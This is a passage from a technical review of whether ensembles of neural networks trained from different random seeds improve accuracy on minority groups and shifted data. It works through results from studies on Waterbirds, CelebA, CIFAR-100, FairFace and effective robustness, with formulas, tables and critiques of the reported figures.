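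| Misleading shortcuts | Scores | Majority vote | Average probability | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | −1, 3, 3 | Right | 0.72, right | 1.67, right |
| Background and lighting | −1, −1, 3 | Wrong | 0.497, wrong | 0.33, right |
| All three | −1, −1, −1 | Wrong | 0.27, wrong | −1, wrong |
| Background, if all three networks use it | −1, −1, −1 | Wrong | 0.27, wrong | −1, wrong |

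The first and last rows describe the same group of images. The individual networks rely on shortcuts to the same degree in both, but in the first row only one of them uses the shortcut that fails.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) analyses this situation in a task with three classes. Every core feature always points to the correct class. Every spurious feature does so in training, but after a shift it has probability $p$ of pointing to a class drawn at random from all three, and so probability $p/3$ of pointing to each wrong class. A network uses some of the features, and its score for a class is the number of those features that point to it, plus a little noise.

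Take a network with two core and three spurious features. It is certain to be wrong if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two point to one wrong class and the third points to the other, the correct class ties for first place. This has probability $6(p/3)^3$, and a random choice between the tied classes is wrong half of the time. The error rate is therefore

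$$2\left(\frac p3\right)^3+\frac12\cdot6\left(\frac p3\right)^3=\frac{5p^3}{27}$$

With $p=0.9$, accuracy is 86.5%, and Lin and colleagues' simulation gives 86.6%. (Their proposition prints the error as $p^3/9$, which does not match the simulation.) Now add the scores of a second network that uses three different spurious features. The pair has four votes for the correct class from core features, so at least four of the six spurious features must point to the same wrong class before it can fail. The error rate becomes

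$$\frac{2p^5}{81}+\frac{17p^6}{729}$$

and accuracy rises to 97.3%. If the second network had used the same three spurious features as the first, every score would simply have doubled and accuracy would have stayed at 86.5%.

Lin and colleagues also give an approximate general formula. If a network uses $n_v$ core and $n_s$ spurious features, its accuracy after the shift is an increasing function of

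$$t=\frac{n_v+(1-p)n_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

The quantity $t$ compares the average support for the correct class with the random variation that the spurious features add. If two networks with the same $t$ share a fraction $\rho$ of their spurious features, combining them multiplies $t$ by $\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. The factor is 1.41 if they share none, 1.15 if they share half and 1 if they share all. When a single spurious feature dominates, both networks rely on it, so adding the second leaves $t$ unchanged.

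The model understates the difficulty of minority groups in two ways. Even with $p=1$, a spurious feature points to the correct class a third of the time, so it is never worse than a guess. In Waterbirds, the background points to the wrong class for every bird in the minority groups. The model also averages accuracy over possible shifts. If all six spurious features point to the same wrong class, they outweigh the four core features and the pair fails. A group with that combination would have close to zero accuracy before and after ensembling, however rarely the combination arose. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze the probability of failure rather than the worst case, which is what worst-group accuracy measures.

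### Thirty-two colours or one

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues built two versions of the MNIST digits. Each MultiColorMNIST image contains 32 coloured patches, and in training the colour of every patch identifies the digit. At test time, each patch takes a random colour with probability $p$. In SingleColorMNIST, all 32 patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. The members of each ensemble share a small two-layer architecture and differ in their random initialisation. The table shows test accuracy.

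| Members | Many colours, $p=0.7$ | Many colours, $p=0.8$ | One colour, $p=0.7$ | One colour, $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 56.0% | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 62.0% | 37.4% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 85.6% | 63.5% | 37.3% | 27.7% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.9% | 37.4% | 27.8% |

An ensemble of sixteen members improves accuracy by about 15 points with many colours, mostly from the first four members, but gives no gain with one colour. A classifier that used only that colour would be right with probability $1-p+p/10$, or 37% and 28% in these two tests. The networks score almost exactly that, so they seem not to use the digit's shape, regardless of seed.

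Lin and colleagues also blacked out one patch at a time and recorded how much the predictions changed. Each network depended on a different subset of the patches, and the ensemble depended on more of them. This supports their explanation of the gain, but the test favours ensembling. The patches fail independently and their misleading colours are spread over nine wrong digits, so they seldom point to the same wrong answer. Ensembling may help less on photographs, where a forest background, green light and leafy texture tend to occur together and would all mislead a network about a waterbird on land.

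With more than two classes, an ensemble can also be right when every network in it is wrong. This cannot happen in Waterbirds or CelebA, which have two classes, because networks that are all wrong choose the same class, and so does their average. Lin and colleagues give the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One network gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because it associates grass with cows. Another gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because it associates brown fur with camels. Both are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly predicts dog.

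Lin and colleagues first noticed such corrections in WiSE-FT, which averages the *weights* of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, with those of a copy fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its mean accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet was 63.0%, compared with 58.1% for the original network and 53.8% for the fine-tuned one. It correctly classified many images that both networks had misclassified. The fine-tuned network was also overconfident, and reducing its confidence raised WiSE-FT's mean accuracy to 64.9%. But WiSE-FT is not a seed ensemble. Its two networks had trained on different data for different purposes, so they are far more likely to use different features than networks that differ only in seed. These results support combining different kinds of model, but they provide little evidence about how much seeds differ.

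### Missing features and misleading features

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose an explanation for why seeds learn different features. It applies to what they call multi-view data, where more than one feature is enough to identify a class. A car, for instance, might be recognisable from its wheels or its headlights. Most photographs show both, so a network that has learned only the wheels already classifies most cars correctly and gets little training signal to learn the headlights. The random starting weights influence which feature the network learns first.

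Some photographs show only the wheels or only the headlights. A network that relies on wheels may fail on a car whose wheels are hidden, while a network trained from another seed recognises the headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for data with this structure, an ensemble of independently trained networks has higher test accuracy than a single one. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes the ensemble as learning more features than any one model. Shah and colleagues constructed a similar case in their experiments, using equally simple features.

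This account concerns useful features on ordinary test data and does not carry over directly to a minority group. A network that detects only wheels has little evidence for or against any class when a car's wheels are hidden. Its class scores may be nearly equal, so one member that recognises the headlights can decide the average. But a network that relies on the background has strong evidence for the wrong class when a waterbird is on land, and the other members have to outweigh it. Multi-view structure could still help the minority group if networks trained from different seeds learned different parts of the bird, such as the bill and the feet, and relied only lightly on the background.

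### Members that share a pretrained network

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights still vary between seeds, as McCoy and colleagues found with 100 networks, but an ensemble of them averages only over fine-tuning runs from those weights. Suppose $q_c(x)$ is the fraction of networks fine-tuned from checkpoint $c$ that get $x$ right. A large ensemble from that checkpoint gets $x$ right if $q_c(x)$ is above one half, even if most other checkpoints would lead to a different answer.

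Suppose 60% of checkpoints almost always lead to the right answer on some example and the other 40% almost always lead to the wrong one. An ensemble whose members are pretrained separately will get the example right once it is large enough. An ensemble built on a single checkpoint has a 60% chance of being right, however many members it has. If the percentages were reversed, the large, separately pretrained ensemble would be wrong, and the single-checkpoint ensemble would have a 40% chance of being right.

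D'Amour and colleagues' design, with five pretrainings and 20 fine-tunings of each, makes it possible to compare the two sources of variation. They report an F statistic for each stress test, which compares the variance between checkpoints with the variance within them. With 20 fine-tunings per checkpoint, a value of $F$ implies that pretraining accounts for roughly

$$\frac{F-1}{F-1+20}$$

of the variance in accuracy. For HANS, $F=4.95$, so the share is about 16%, and fine-tuning accounts for the rest. For a test with added spelling errors, $F=25.1$ and the share is 55%. These are rough estimates because there were only five checkpoints, but the importance of the pretraining seed clearly depends on the test. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that repeating the pretraining might make networks vary even more. On HANS, it seems to add only modestly to the variation that fine-tuning already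 produces.

Results from the image networks suggest less strongly that a shared starting point makes errors more alike. On ImageNet, the disagreement-error ratio was 0.66 for the separately trained ResNet-50 networks and 0.46 for the BiT networks, which started from the same pretrained checkpoint. On ObjectNet, the ratios were 0.69 and 0.53. BiT is also larger and was trained on far more data, so shared pretraining may not be the cause of its lower ratios.

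Five checkpoints is a small sample, but pretraining more takes a lot of compute. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 versions of a smaller BERT that differ in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Pretraining each one took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. The researchers fine-tuned every version five times per task. To measure the uncertainty in the results, they proposed repeatedly resampling the checkpoints and, separately, the test examples, both at random with replacement, and recalculating the average score each time. The spread of those averages reflects both the choice of checkpoints and the limited test set. A larger test set cannot make up for too few checkpoints, so a result from many fine-tunings of one public checkpoint may not hold for another.

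In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly compared the two kinds of ensemble using reward models, which score a language model's outputs by how much people would probably like them. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times per task. They then used the reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries, and a larger reward model judged these choices against the original model's summaries. With the largest members, ensembles of five separately pretrained networks won 90% of the comparisons, ensembles that shared a pretraining seed won 87.3%, and single networks averaged 85.3%. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later designs that save computation by giving members a common backbone, which also gives up the variation from separate pretraining. Separate pretraining did not remove shared errors, however. When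 Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against each reward model separately, three of the five led it to format roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Training against the ensemble of all five also gave roughly 50%.

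## Measured effects on minority groups in real data

The strongest evidence that ensembling helps groups with low accuracy comes from *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023). *FAIR-Ensemble* argues that ensembling networks that differ only in their random seeds makes a classifier fairer, even without group labels.

### Hard classes gain more than easy ones

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, datasets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. Every class has the same number of training images, so none is rare. Ko and colleagues tested six architectures on each dataset, including four sizes of ResNet, and built ensembles of up to 20 networks, or 50 in a few experiments. They ranked the classes by the test accuracy of a single base network, then tracked accuracy on the ten best and ten worst classes as the ensemble grew.

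On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 20 ResNet-18s raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 49.70% to 59.13%. Accuracy on the ten best classes rose from 92.00% to 94.19%, and average accuracy over all classes rose from 73.57% to 78.15%. Across all architectures and both datasets, the worst classes gained between 5.2 and 12.9 points and the best between 1.1 and 3.9. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, while accuracy on the worst classes was still improving at 20.

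The networks also disagreed far more often about the weak classes. Two ResNet-18 networks predicted different classes for 39.89% of the CIFAR-100 images in the worst ten classes, compared with 7.78% in the best ten. On TinyImageNet the rates were 33.21% and 9.22%.

As in two-class tasks, the disagreement rate limits how much a vote can gain. Let $s_k$ be the share of members that choose class $k$ for an image. If the true class $y$ wins the vote, the ensemble beats its average member by $1-s_y$ on that image. Two members chosen at random disagree with probability

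$$1-\sum_k s_k^2\;\ge\;1-\max_k s_k$$

and the right-hand side is $1-s_y$ when the true class wins. The gain therefore can't exceed the disagreement rate. The ResNet-18 ensembles achieved about a quarter of this limit: 24% for the worst CIFAR-100 classes and 28% for the best, and 25% and 26% on TinyImageNet. A given amount of disagreement was thus worth about the same in easy and hard classes, and the hard classes gained more because they had more of it.

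Most of the disagreement came from the order of the training batches. When Ko and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, changing only the starting weights or the random augmentation had little effect on how the runs developed. They note that their learning rates were fairly high, which makes batch order matter more. People usually fine-tune pretrained networks at lower learning rates, so the resulting networks may differ less from seed to seed.

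The choice of baseline probably inflates the gain for the worst classes. The same base network's accuracy is used both to pick those classes and as the baseline for measuring the gain, so some of them are classes on which this run scored low by chance. A rough calculation, based on the disagreement rate and CIFAR-100's only 100 test images per class, suggests a bias of two or three points, which would still leave most of the 9.43-point gain.

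The worst classes also did not always gain more from ensembling than the average class. On TinyImageNet, the ten worst classes gained 6.65 points with a ResNet-34, while the average class gained 6.71. With a vision transformer, the gains were 5.22 and 5.74 points. This is unsurprising if very hard classes contain many images that hardly any of the individual networks classify correctly.

### Large ratios and small improvements

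Ko and colleagues' graphs show the ensemble's accuracy divided by the base network's accuracy. For the same gain in percentage points, this ratio is higher for groups that start with lower accuracy. The next table compares three measures for their ensembles of 20 ResNet-18 networks. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Data and group | One network | Ensemble | Gain in points | Relative gain in accuracy | Share of errors removed |
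|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ten best classes | 92.00% | 94.19% | 2.19 | 2% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100, ten worst classes | 49.70% | 59.13% | 9.43 | 19% | 19% |
| TinyImageNet, ten best classes | 84.20% | 86.64% | 2.44 | 3% | 15% |
| TinyImageNet, ten worst classes | 16.60% | 24.82% | 8.22 | 50% | 10% |
| CelebA, everyone | 92.02% | 94.04% | 2.02 | 2% | 25% |
| CelebA, blond men | 9.44% | 21.80% | 12.36 | 131% | 14% |

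Ensembling raises accuracy most for the weakest groups, both in percentage points and in relative terms, but it removes a smaller share of their errors than of all errors. On CelebA, it removed a quarter of all errors but only about a seventh of those on blond men.

The ratio also makes a result on corrupted images harder to interpret. When Ko and colleagues increased the corruption of CIFAR-100 photographs from the lowest severity to the highest, the maximum relative gain rose from 20.18% to 40.17%. Corruption lowers the starting accuracy, so the ratio could rise even if the gain in percentage points stayed the same.

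### Blond men in CelebA

CelebA is the only dataset in the study with a well-known spurious correlation, so its result is the most relevant here. The rise from 9.44% to 21.80% is the largest in the table, but its interpretation depends on the group, the baseline and how the ensemble combines predictions.

The text attributes the 9.44% to the protected male attribute, but it must refer to blond men. Most men in CelebA are not blond, and a network with 92% average accuracy could not be wrong about 91% of all men. The usual test set also contains 180 blond men, and 17 correct answers out of 180 is 9.44%. The ensemble would then have recognised about 39 of them, or 22 more. Those 22 are a small part of the overall improvement of about 400 of the 19,962 test images.

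Accuracy on blond men rose by a factor of 2.31, although a majority vote can be at most twice as accurate as its average member. According to the paper's appendix, the baseline is a single base network shared by all the comparisons, not the mean of the 20 members. One possible explanation is that this network was worse than average on blond men. For a vote of 20 to reach 21.80%, the members would have to average at least 10.90%, even if every tie counted as correct. If they averaged 15%, for example, combining them would have added 6.8 points instead of 12.36.

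The combination rule is another possible explanation. Ko and colleagues describe ensembling as averaging predictions, and the factor of two does not apply to averaged probabilities. A few members that assigned a man a high probability of being blond could have outweighed many that slightly favoured "not blond". The reported accuracies are consistent with either explanation or both.

A figure caption gives a larger gain for blond men, of up to 14.99 points. This seems to be the best result among several experiments that varied different sources of randomness, so 12.36 points better represents the gain from an ordinary ensemble.

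The baseline is also very low compared with other work. Liu and colleagues' network classified 47.2% of blond men correctly, more than twice the accuracy of Ko and colleagues' whole ensemble. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) likewise reports that worst-group error on this task fell to nearly 50% for wide networks. The ensemble's average accuracy of 94.04% is also slightly below the 94.8% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained from single networks trained to convergence.

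Ko and colleagues give their training settings for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but not for CelebA, so the cause of the low baseline is uncertain. Training from random weights could explain part of it, since *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* found that pretrained networks did better. Model selection could explain more, because Liu and colleagues tuned for worst-group accuracy. Whatever the cause, a gain from 9.44% doesn't show how much an ensemble would add to a network that starts at 47%.

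The result shows that the networks did not fail on blond men in exactly the same way. If only about 9% of the networks had classified each blond man correctly, a vote across many networks would have pushed accuracy towards zero. Some blond men must have been much easier to classify than others, or the networks that classified them correctly must have been unusually confident. A group can therefore benefit from ensembling even when its average accuracy is far below 50%, contrary to the 50% rule of Rystrøm and colleagues.

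### Hard images and misleading features

Ko and colleagues conclude from the disagreement rates that poor performance on weak groups does not come from a "systemic failure", and that ensembling can therefore overcome it. This is partly right for the hard classes, because many errors vary from seed to seed and averaging removes some of them. But the ensemble of 20 ResNet-18 networks still misclassified 40.87% of the images in the worst CIFAR-100 classes. More networks would not have removed most of the remaining errors, since accuracy levelled off slowly as some of the ensembles grew towards 50 members.

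The same classes were also difficult across architectures, with boy, girl, lizard, otter and seal among the ten worst for all six kinds of ensemble. These failures are systematic by class, even though different networks misclassify different photographs of otters.

Having many classes also helps, because the wrong votes on a photograph of an otter can be split among several other animals, so "otter" can win with less than half the votes. In CelebA, where the only classes are "blond" and "not blond", if just 40% of the networks classified a blond man correctly, the other 60% would all vote "not blond" and the ensemble would be wrong.

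The errors also have different causes. An otter is hard to recognise because it looks like several other animals, and small differences in training can change which of them a network predicts. For a blond man, the correlation between gender and hair colour biases every network towards the same answer. Ko and colleagues measured disagreement by class on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but not on blond men, so their evidence against a systemic failure comes from groups without a known spurious feature. On blond men, the ensemble's error rate was still 86% of the base network's.

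Their smaller experiment on census records is closer to the CelebA case because it also has only two classes. They trained ensembles of ten small networks to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then measured accuracy on high earners in different demographic categories. Single networks correctly classified 23% to 32% of the people in these groups. With all sources of randomness included, ensembling added 0.0 to 1.7 percentage points.

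The largest of these gains was for high-earning Black people, from 24.02% to 25.73%. The paper highlights an improvement of 2.53 points for American Indian and Eskimo people, but that comes from a version of the experiment with a spread of 4.73 points. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 79.93% to 79.68%. If most networks misclassify the same high earners, voting can correct few of those errors, so small gains like these would be expected.

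### Gaps can widen when nobody loses

Fairness research often compares groups with each other, which can lead to a different conclusion than looking at the worst group alone. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that seed ensembles often widen the gap between demographic groups.

The researchers trained networks on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, to predict age, gender or race, and tested them on FairFace and a second collection, UTKFace. They also trained networks on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, to identify those with no abnormal finding. The study covers five architectures and 15 combinations of dataset, target and demographic category. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks, and the researchers repeated everything five times, training 1,000 networks in total.

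One measure is the difference in *true positive rate*, or recall, between two groups. This is the gap in accuracy between members of the two groups who have the same label. The table shows how this gap changed for ResNet-50 ensembles on some of the face tasks.

| Test data | Target | Categories compared | Gap, one network | Change in gap | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Men and women | 15.3 points | +1.7 | +2.2 |
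| FairFace | Gender | Older and younger | 11.4 points | −0.7 | +1.4 |
| UTKFace | Age | Men and women | 24.0 points | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | Gender | Older and younger | 8.7 points | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| UTKFace | Race | Older and younger | 7.3 points | +0.7 | +2.1 |

On FairFace, four of the six combinations of target and category showed a significant change in at least one fairness measure. Some gaps narrowed, but the largest changes were increases in the gap. The effect was smaller on the X-rays, where ensembling improved overall performance less, but the gap in true positive rate between age categories still grew by 0.8 points from 17.4.

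The accuracy gap between two groups can widen even when both improve, because the better group may gain more, as in the earlier example of a vote of five. Worst-group accuracy rises whenever the worst group gains, assuming that no other group falls below it. A method can also narrow the gap by making the better group worse, without helping any group.

Schweighofer and colleagues directly tested whether ensembling causes harm. It significantly raised overall accuracy for both demographic categories in every task, and it did not significantly lower the true positive rate or raise the false positive rate for either category. These two rates cover both labels, so the study found no significant harm to any combination of label and category. But with only five repetitions, it could have missed a small loss.

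In the age task on FairFace, the true positive rate rose for men but stayed constant for women, so the 1.7-point increase in the gap came almost entirely from men. Women's overall accuracy still improved because the networks made fewer false positive errors. If women in the positive class were the worst group, worst-group accuracy did not change even though average accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

### Why one group benefits more

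Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to *predictive diversity*, which measures how much members differ in the probability they give to the true class. For $K$ test examples and $N$ members, it is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n(y_k\mid x_k)\right)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n(y_k\mid x_k)\right]$$

The groups differed substantially in diversity in the tasks with uneven gains they examined, and only slightly in those without.

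They then created this difference deliberately, using pictures of T-shirts and shirts. Each input contained two pictures. One group's inputs repeated the same picture, while the other's showed two different examples of the same garment, which gave the networks more ways to identify it. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4% and increased the gap in true positive rate between the groups from 8.0 to 13.3 points. The group with two different pictures improved, while the other did not change significantly.

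In a second version, one group received a picture and random noise, while the other received a picture and a blend of noise and a second picture. When both groups had only noise beside the first picture, ensembling added 0.5 points of accuracy and barely changed the gap between the groups. When the second picture was completely clear, ensembling added 3.0 points and widened the gap by 5.5 points. This is good evidence that diversity can cause uneven gains, at least when the diversity comes from having more useful information.

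The diversity formula gives exactly the amount by which averaging reduces log-loss, but diversity alone does not determine whether accuracy rises. In the earlier log-loss example, a large ensemble has a diversity of 0.39 and an accuracy of zero.

Schweighofer and colleagues worked mostly with much stronger networks. On the face tasks, single networks averaged between 78% and 92% accuracy, so when networks disagreed, most of them should usually have been right. The categories were also not chosen for having a spurious feature that gave the wrong answer. They found no significant harm, which is encouraging for ordinary demographic differences but is weaker evidence about groups like blond men, on which most networks fail.

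They also found that ensembles respond more to changes in the decision threshold, because their probabilities match actual frequencies more closely. Using this sensitivity to set a separate threshold for each demographic category reduced the ensemble's gap in true positive rate between racial categories from 7.0 to 4.1 percentage points in the FairFace age task, while overall accuracy rose from 81.6% to 81.8%. The same approach might help blond men whose average probability is higher in the ensemble but still below one half. Unlike a plain ensemble, it requires labelled examples to choose the thresholds and knowledge of each person's category at prediction time.

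### When the training data are balanced

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, report more consistently positive results. They examine two reasons for poor performance on a group: too few training examples and a harder task. They combine up to 20 networks in an ensemble and average the results over five splits of the data.

The first experiments use artificial data in which both causes are controlled. In one, men make up 20% of the training examples, and 40% of the women's labels are flipped at random. Ensembling improved accuracy for both groups, raising the average from 75.3% to 78.3% and reducing the gap between men and women from 1.9 points to almost zero. But randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour one wrong answer, so they are a poor model of a spurious correlation.

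For CelebA, Claucich and colleagues used pretrained ResNet-50 networks and gave all four combinations of gender and hair colour the same number of examples to avoid the known spurious correlation. They then varied the proportion of men. With equal numbers of men and women, the networks were less accurate on men, so they took men to be the harder group. Training on 80% men reduced the gap by 3.4 points. At that ratio, ensembling raised accuracy by another 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women.

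These gains, measured on all men after removing the correlation, are hard to compare with Ko and colleagues' much larger gain of 12.36 points, measured on blond men with the correlation intact. The single networks in the balanced experiment probably also had fewer errors to correct.

Claucich and colleagues trained networks to detect lung opacity on CheXpert, using 40% men and 60% women. The accuracy gap between the sexes was smallest with three networks in the ensemble. Accuracy for women started lower but rose more and overtook accuracy for men, so adding further networks widened the gap again even though accuracy rose for both. Choosing the ensemble size with the smallest gap would have meant stopping at three, although a larger ensemble had higher worst-group accuracy.

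Claucich and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles narrow gaps is less general than it may seem, because they chose the 80% and 40% ratios that gave good results for both accuracy and fairness. Schweighofer and colleagues tested a fixed set of tasks and found that gaps sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened. Together, the two studies suggest that without a strong spurious correlation, seed ensembles usually improve accuracy for both groups, but which group gains more depends on the task.

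### Few direct tests on the standard benchmarks

Very few studies have measured ordinary seed ensembles on the common spurious-correlation benchmarks, which include Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI uses the MNLI sentence pairs, and its spurious feature is the presence of words such as "never", which tend to accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. Single networks have plenty of room to improve on both of these text datasets. Liu and colleagues report that standard training reaches 82.4% average and 67.9% worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, and 92.6% and 57.4% on CivilComments.

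*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) covers six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with shifts that occur in real applications. One of them is CivilComments, which WILDS scores by worst-group accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues found that combining separately trained models generally improved performance across the study but failed for large fine-tuned language models. For those models, methods that estimate a probability distribution over some of a network's weights were much more accurate. The ensemble members all start from the same pretrained network, so one plausible reason is that fine-tuning leaves them too similar.

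Other work uses "ensemble" for networks that differ in more than their random seed. The WILDS experiments in *Laplace Redux* (2021) combine five published networks trained with different methods for coping with new domains. The paper attributes changes in accuracy to these differences in training, so its results cannot show the effect of changing the seed alone.

In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024) use networks that share an architecture and start from different random weights. They mainly study distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to reproduce the predictions of larger "teachers". They focus on teachers whose last layer has been retrained on group-balanced data, so these teachers already rely less on the spurious feature than networks with standard training do.

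Kenfack and colleagues found that learning from several such teachers could substantially reduce the student's worst-group accuracy. Following the majority of teachers did not always help underrepresented groups. The researchers' alternative gives more weight to teachers that push the student in a different direction from a deliberately biased network, and it sometimes outperformed a majority vote of the teachers. The student's smaller size may explain much of the loss, because students as large as their teachers showed less disparity. The experiments show that a group can lose accuracy when a smaller network replaces an ensemble, but they don't establish how well an ensemble of ordinary networks would do.

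## Whether gains in average accuracy carry over to shifted data

Few studies test ensembles directly on minority groups, so results on shifted data may seem a reasonable substitute. A shifted test set has the same classes as the training data, but its images come from another source or contain added corruption. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their individual members on such data. In a typical example, *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) compares a standard ensemble with a single network on CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing levels of corruption. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracies.

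| Corruption level | One network | Ensemble | Gain in points | Increase in odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.65% | 91.58% | 1.93 | 26% |
| 1 | 81.35% | 84.06% | 2.71 | 21% |
| 3 | 70.13% | 73.13% | 3.00 | 16% |
| 5 | 53.51% | 56.05% | 2.54 | 11% |

Ensembling raises accuracy by more percentage points on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it raises the odds of a correct prediction (accuracy divided by error rate) by less. To decide whether the ensemble is unusually robust, we need to know how much any classifier equally accurate on clean images would gain under the same shift.

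### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, supply such a standard. They take a large set of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, plot each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original test set, and fit a line. The line predicts how well a new model should do under the shift, given its ordinary accuracy. *Effective robustness* is the accuracy above that prediction. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives the definition in essentially this form:

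$$\beta(a)=\operatorname{expit}\big(w\,\operatorname{logit}(a)+b\big),\qquad \rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ord}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(a)=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ is the log-odds, expit is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. Taori and colleagues use this scale because it gave the best linear fits.

Suppose that $w=1$ and $b=-1.2$, so the shift divides every model's odds of being right by $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$. A single network with 90% ordinary accuracy has odds of 9, which fall to 2.71 under the shift, for an accuracy of 73.1%. An ensemble with 92% ordinary accuracy has odds of 11.5, which fall to 3.46, for an accuracy of 77.6%. If the ensemble scores 77.6%, it has gained 2 points on the ordinary test and 4.5 on the shifted one, but its effective robustness is zero because a single network with 92%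 ordinary accuracy should do equally well. If the ensemble scored 80% on the shifted test, its effective robustness would be 2.4 points.

### Ensembles follow the same line as single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues applied this test to seed ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks, each with a different architecture. They built the ensembles from five seeds of each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures, averaging the probabilities of four seeds at a time.

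The main shifted test sets were CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but draws its images from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, which was collected by repeating the original ImageNet process. Abe and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a similar repeat of CIFAR-10, and on artificially corrupted images. They measured classification error, log-loss, squared error (the Brier score) and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

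Abe and colleagues found that ensembles did better than their members under shift, but only by as much as their performance on unshifted data predicted. They fitted lines relating the two error rates, without a logit transform. On ImageNetV2, error on unshifted data accounted for 99.5% of the variation in shifted error across 93 single networks and 274 ensembles. The fit was looser for CIFAR-10 networks, at about 85%, so a small advantage for ensembles would have been harder to detect. Under heavy corruption, the results for single networks no longer followed a clear line, but those for ensembles still overlapped with them. The one exception was a common calibration measure, on which ensembles did somewhat better than predicted on CIFAR-10.1 but not on the other two main shifted sets.

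Ensembles that combined different architectures also followed the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. Abe and colleagues built these ensembles by sorting networks into bands by ordinary accuracy and drawing four at random from each band.

Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images because the shift made each network less sure. When they compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same on ordinary and shifted data. If minority groups behave the same way, networks that confidently follow the background will not start to disagree just because a waterbird on land is unusual, so averaging will not have more to correct.

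### Three baselines for judging an ensemble

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one network of similar design but four times the width. The two were almost equally accurate, at 94.26% and 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% and 86.26% on CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for many of the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements in squared error was 0.81 on ordinary data and 0.77 on shifted data.

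Part of this correlation arises because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18, so an image on which that network did unusually badly makes both the ensemble and the wide network look good. But the control pairs also shared a baseline, and the ensemble and the wide network improved on the same images about as consistently as two equally accurate ensembles or two equally accurate single networks did.

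Comparing an ensemble with one of its members shows whether training an existing network with more seeds is worthwhile. Comparing the ensemble with an equally accurate larger network shows whether averaging affects performance on shifted data beyond the benefit of higher accuracy. A developer with a fixed budget also needs to compare the ensemble with a single network that takes the same compute to train and run.

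These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same ensemble. Suppose one member scores 60% on the worst group and the ensemble scores 65%. Suppose also that a larger network with the same average accuracy as the ensemble scores 65%, and one trained with the same compute as the ensemble scores 68%. Adding members to the existing network helps the worst group, but averaging has no special effect on that group, since the equally accurate network does just as well. A developer starting from nothing should train the network that scores 68%.

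A single network that matches an ensemble's accuracy may need more weights than the ensemble. The number of weights in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, so making the single network four times as wide could give it about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

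### Why the line does not settle the question for minority groups

Abe and colleagues' measures average over the whole shifted test set, so an ensemble can stay exactly on the line without improving on the worst group. In the numerical example above, suppose one group makes up 10% of the shifted data and both the single network and the ensemble score 30% on it. The overall gain from 73.1% to 77.6% then comes entirely from the other 90%, where accuracy rises from 77.9% to 82.9%.

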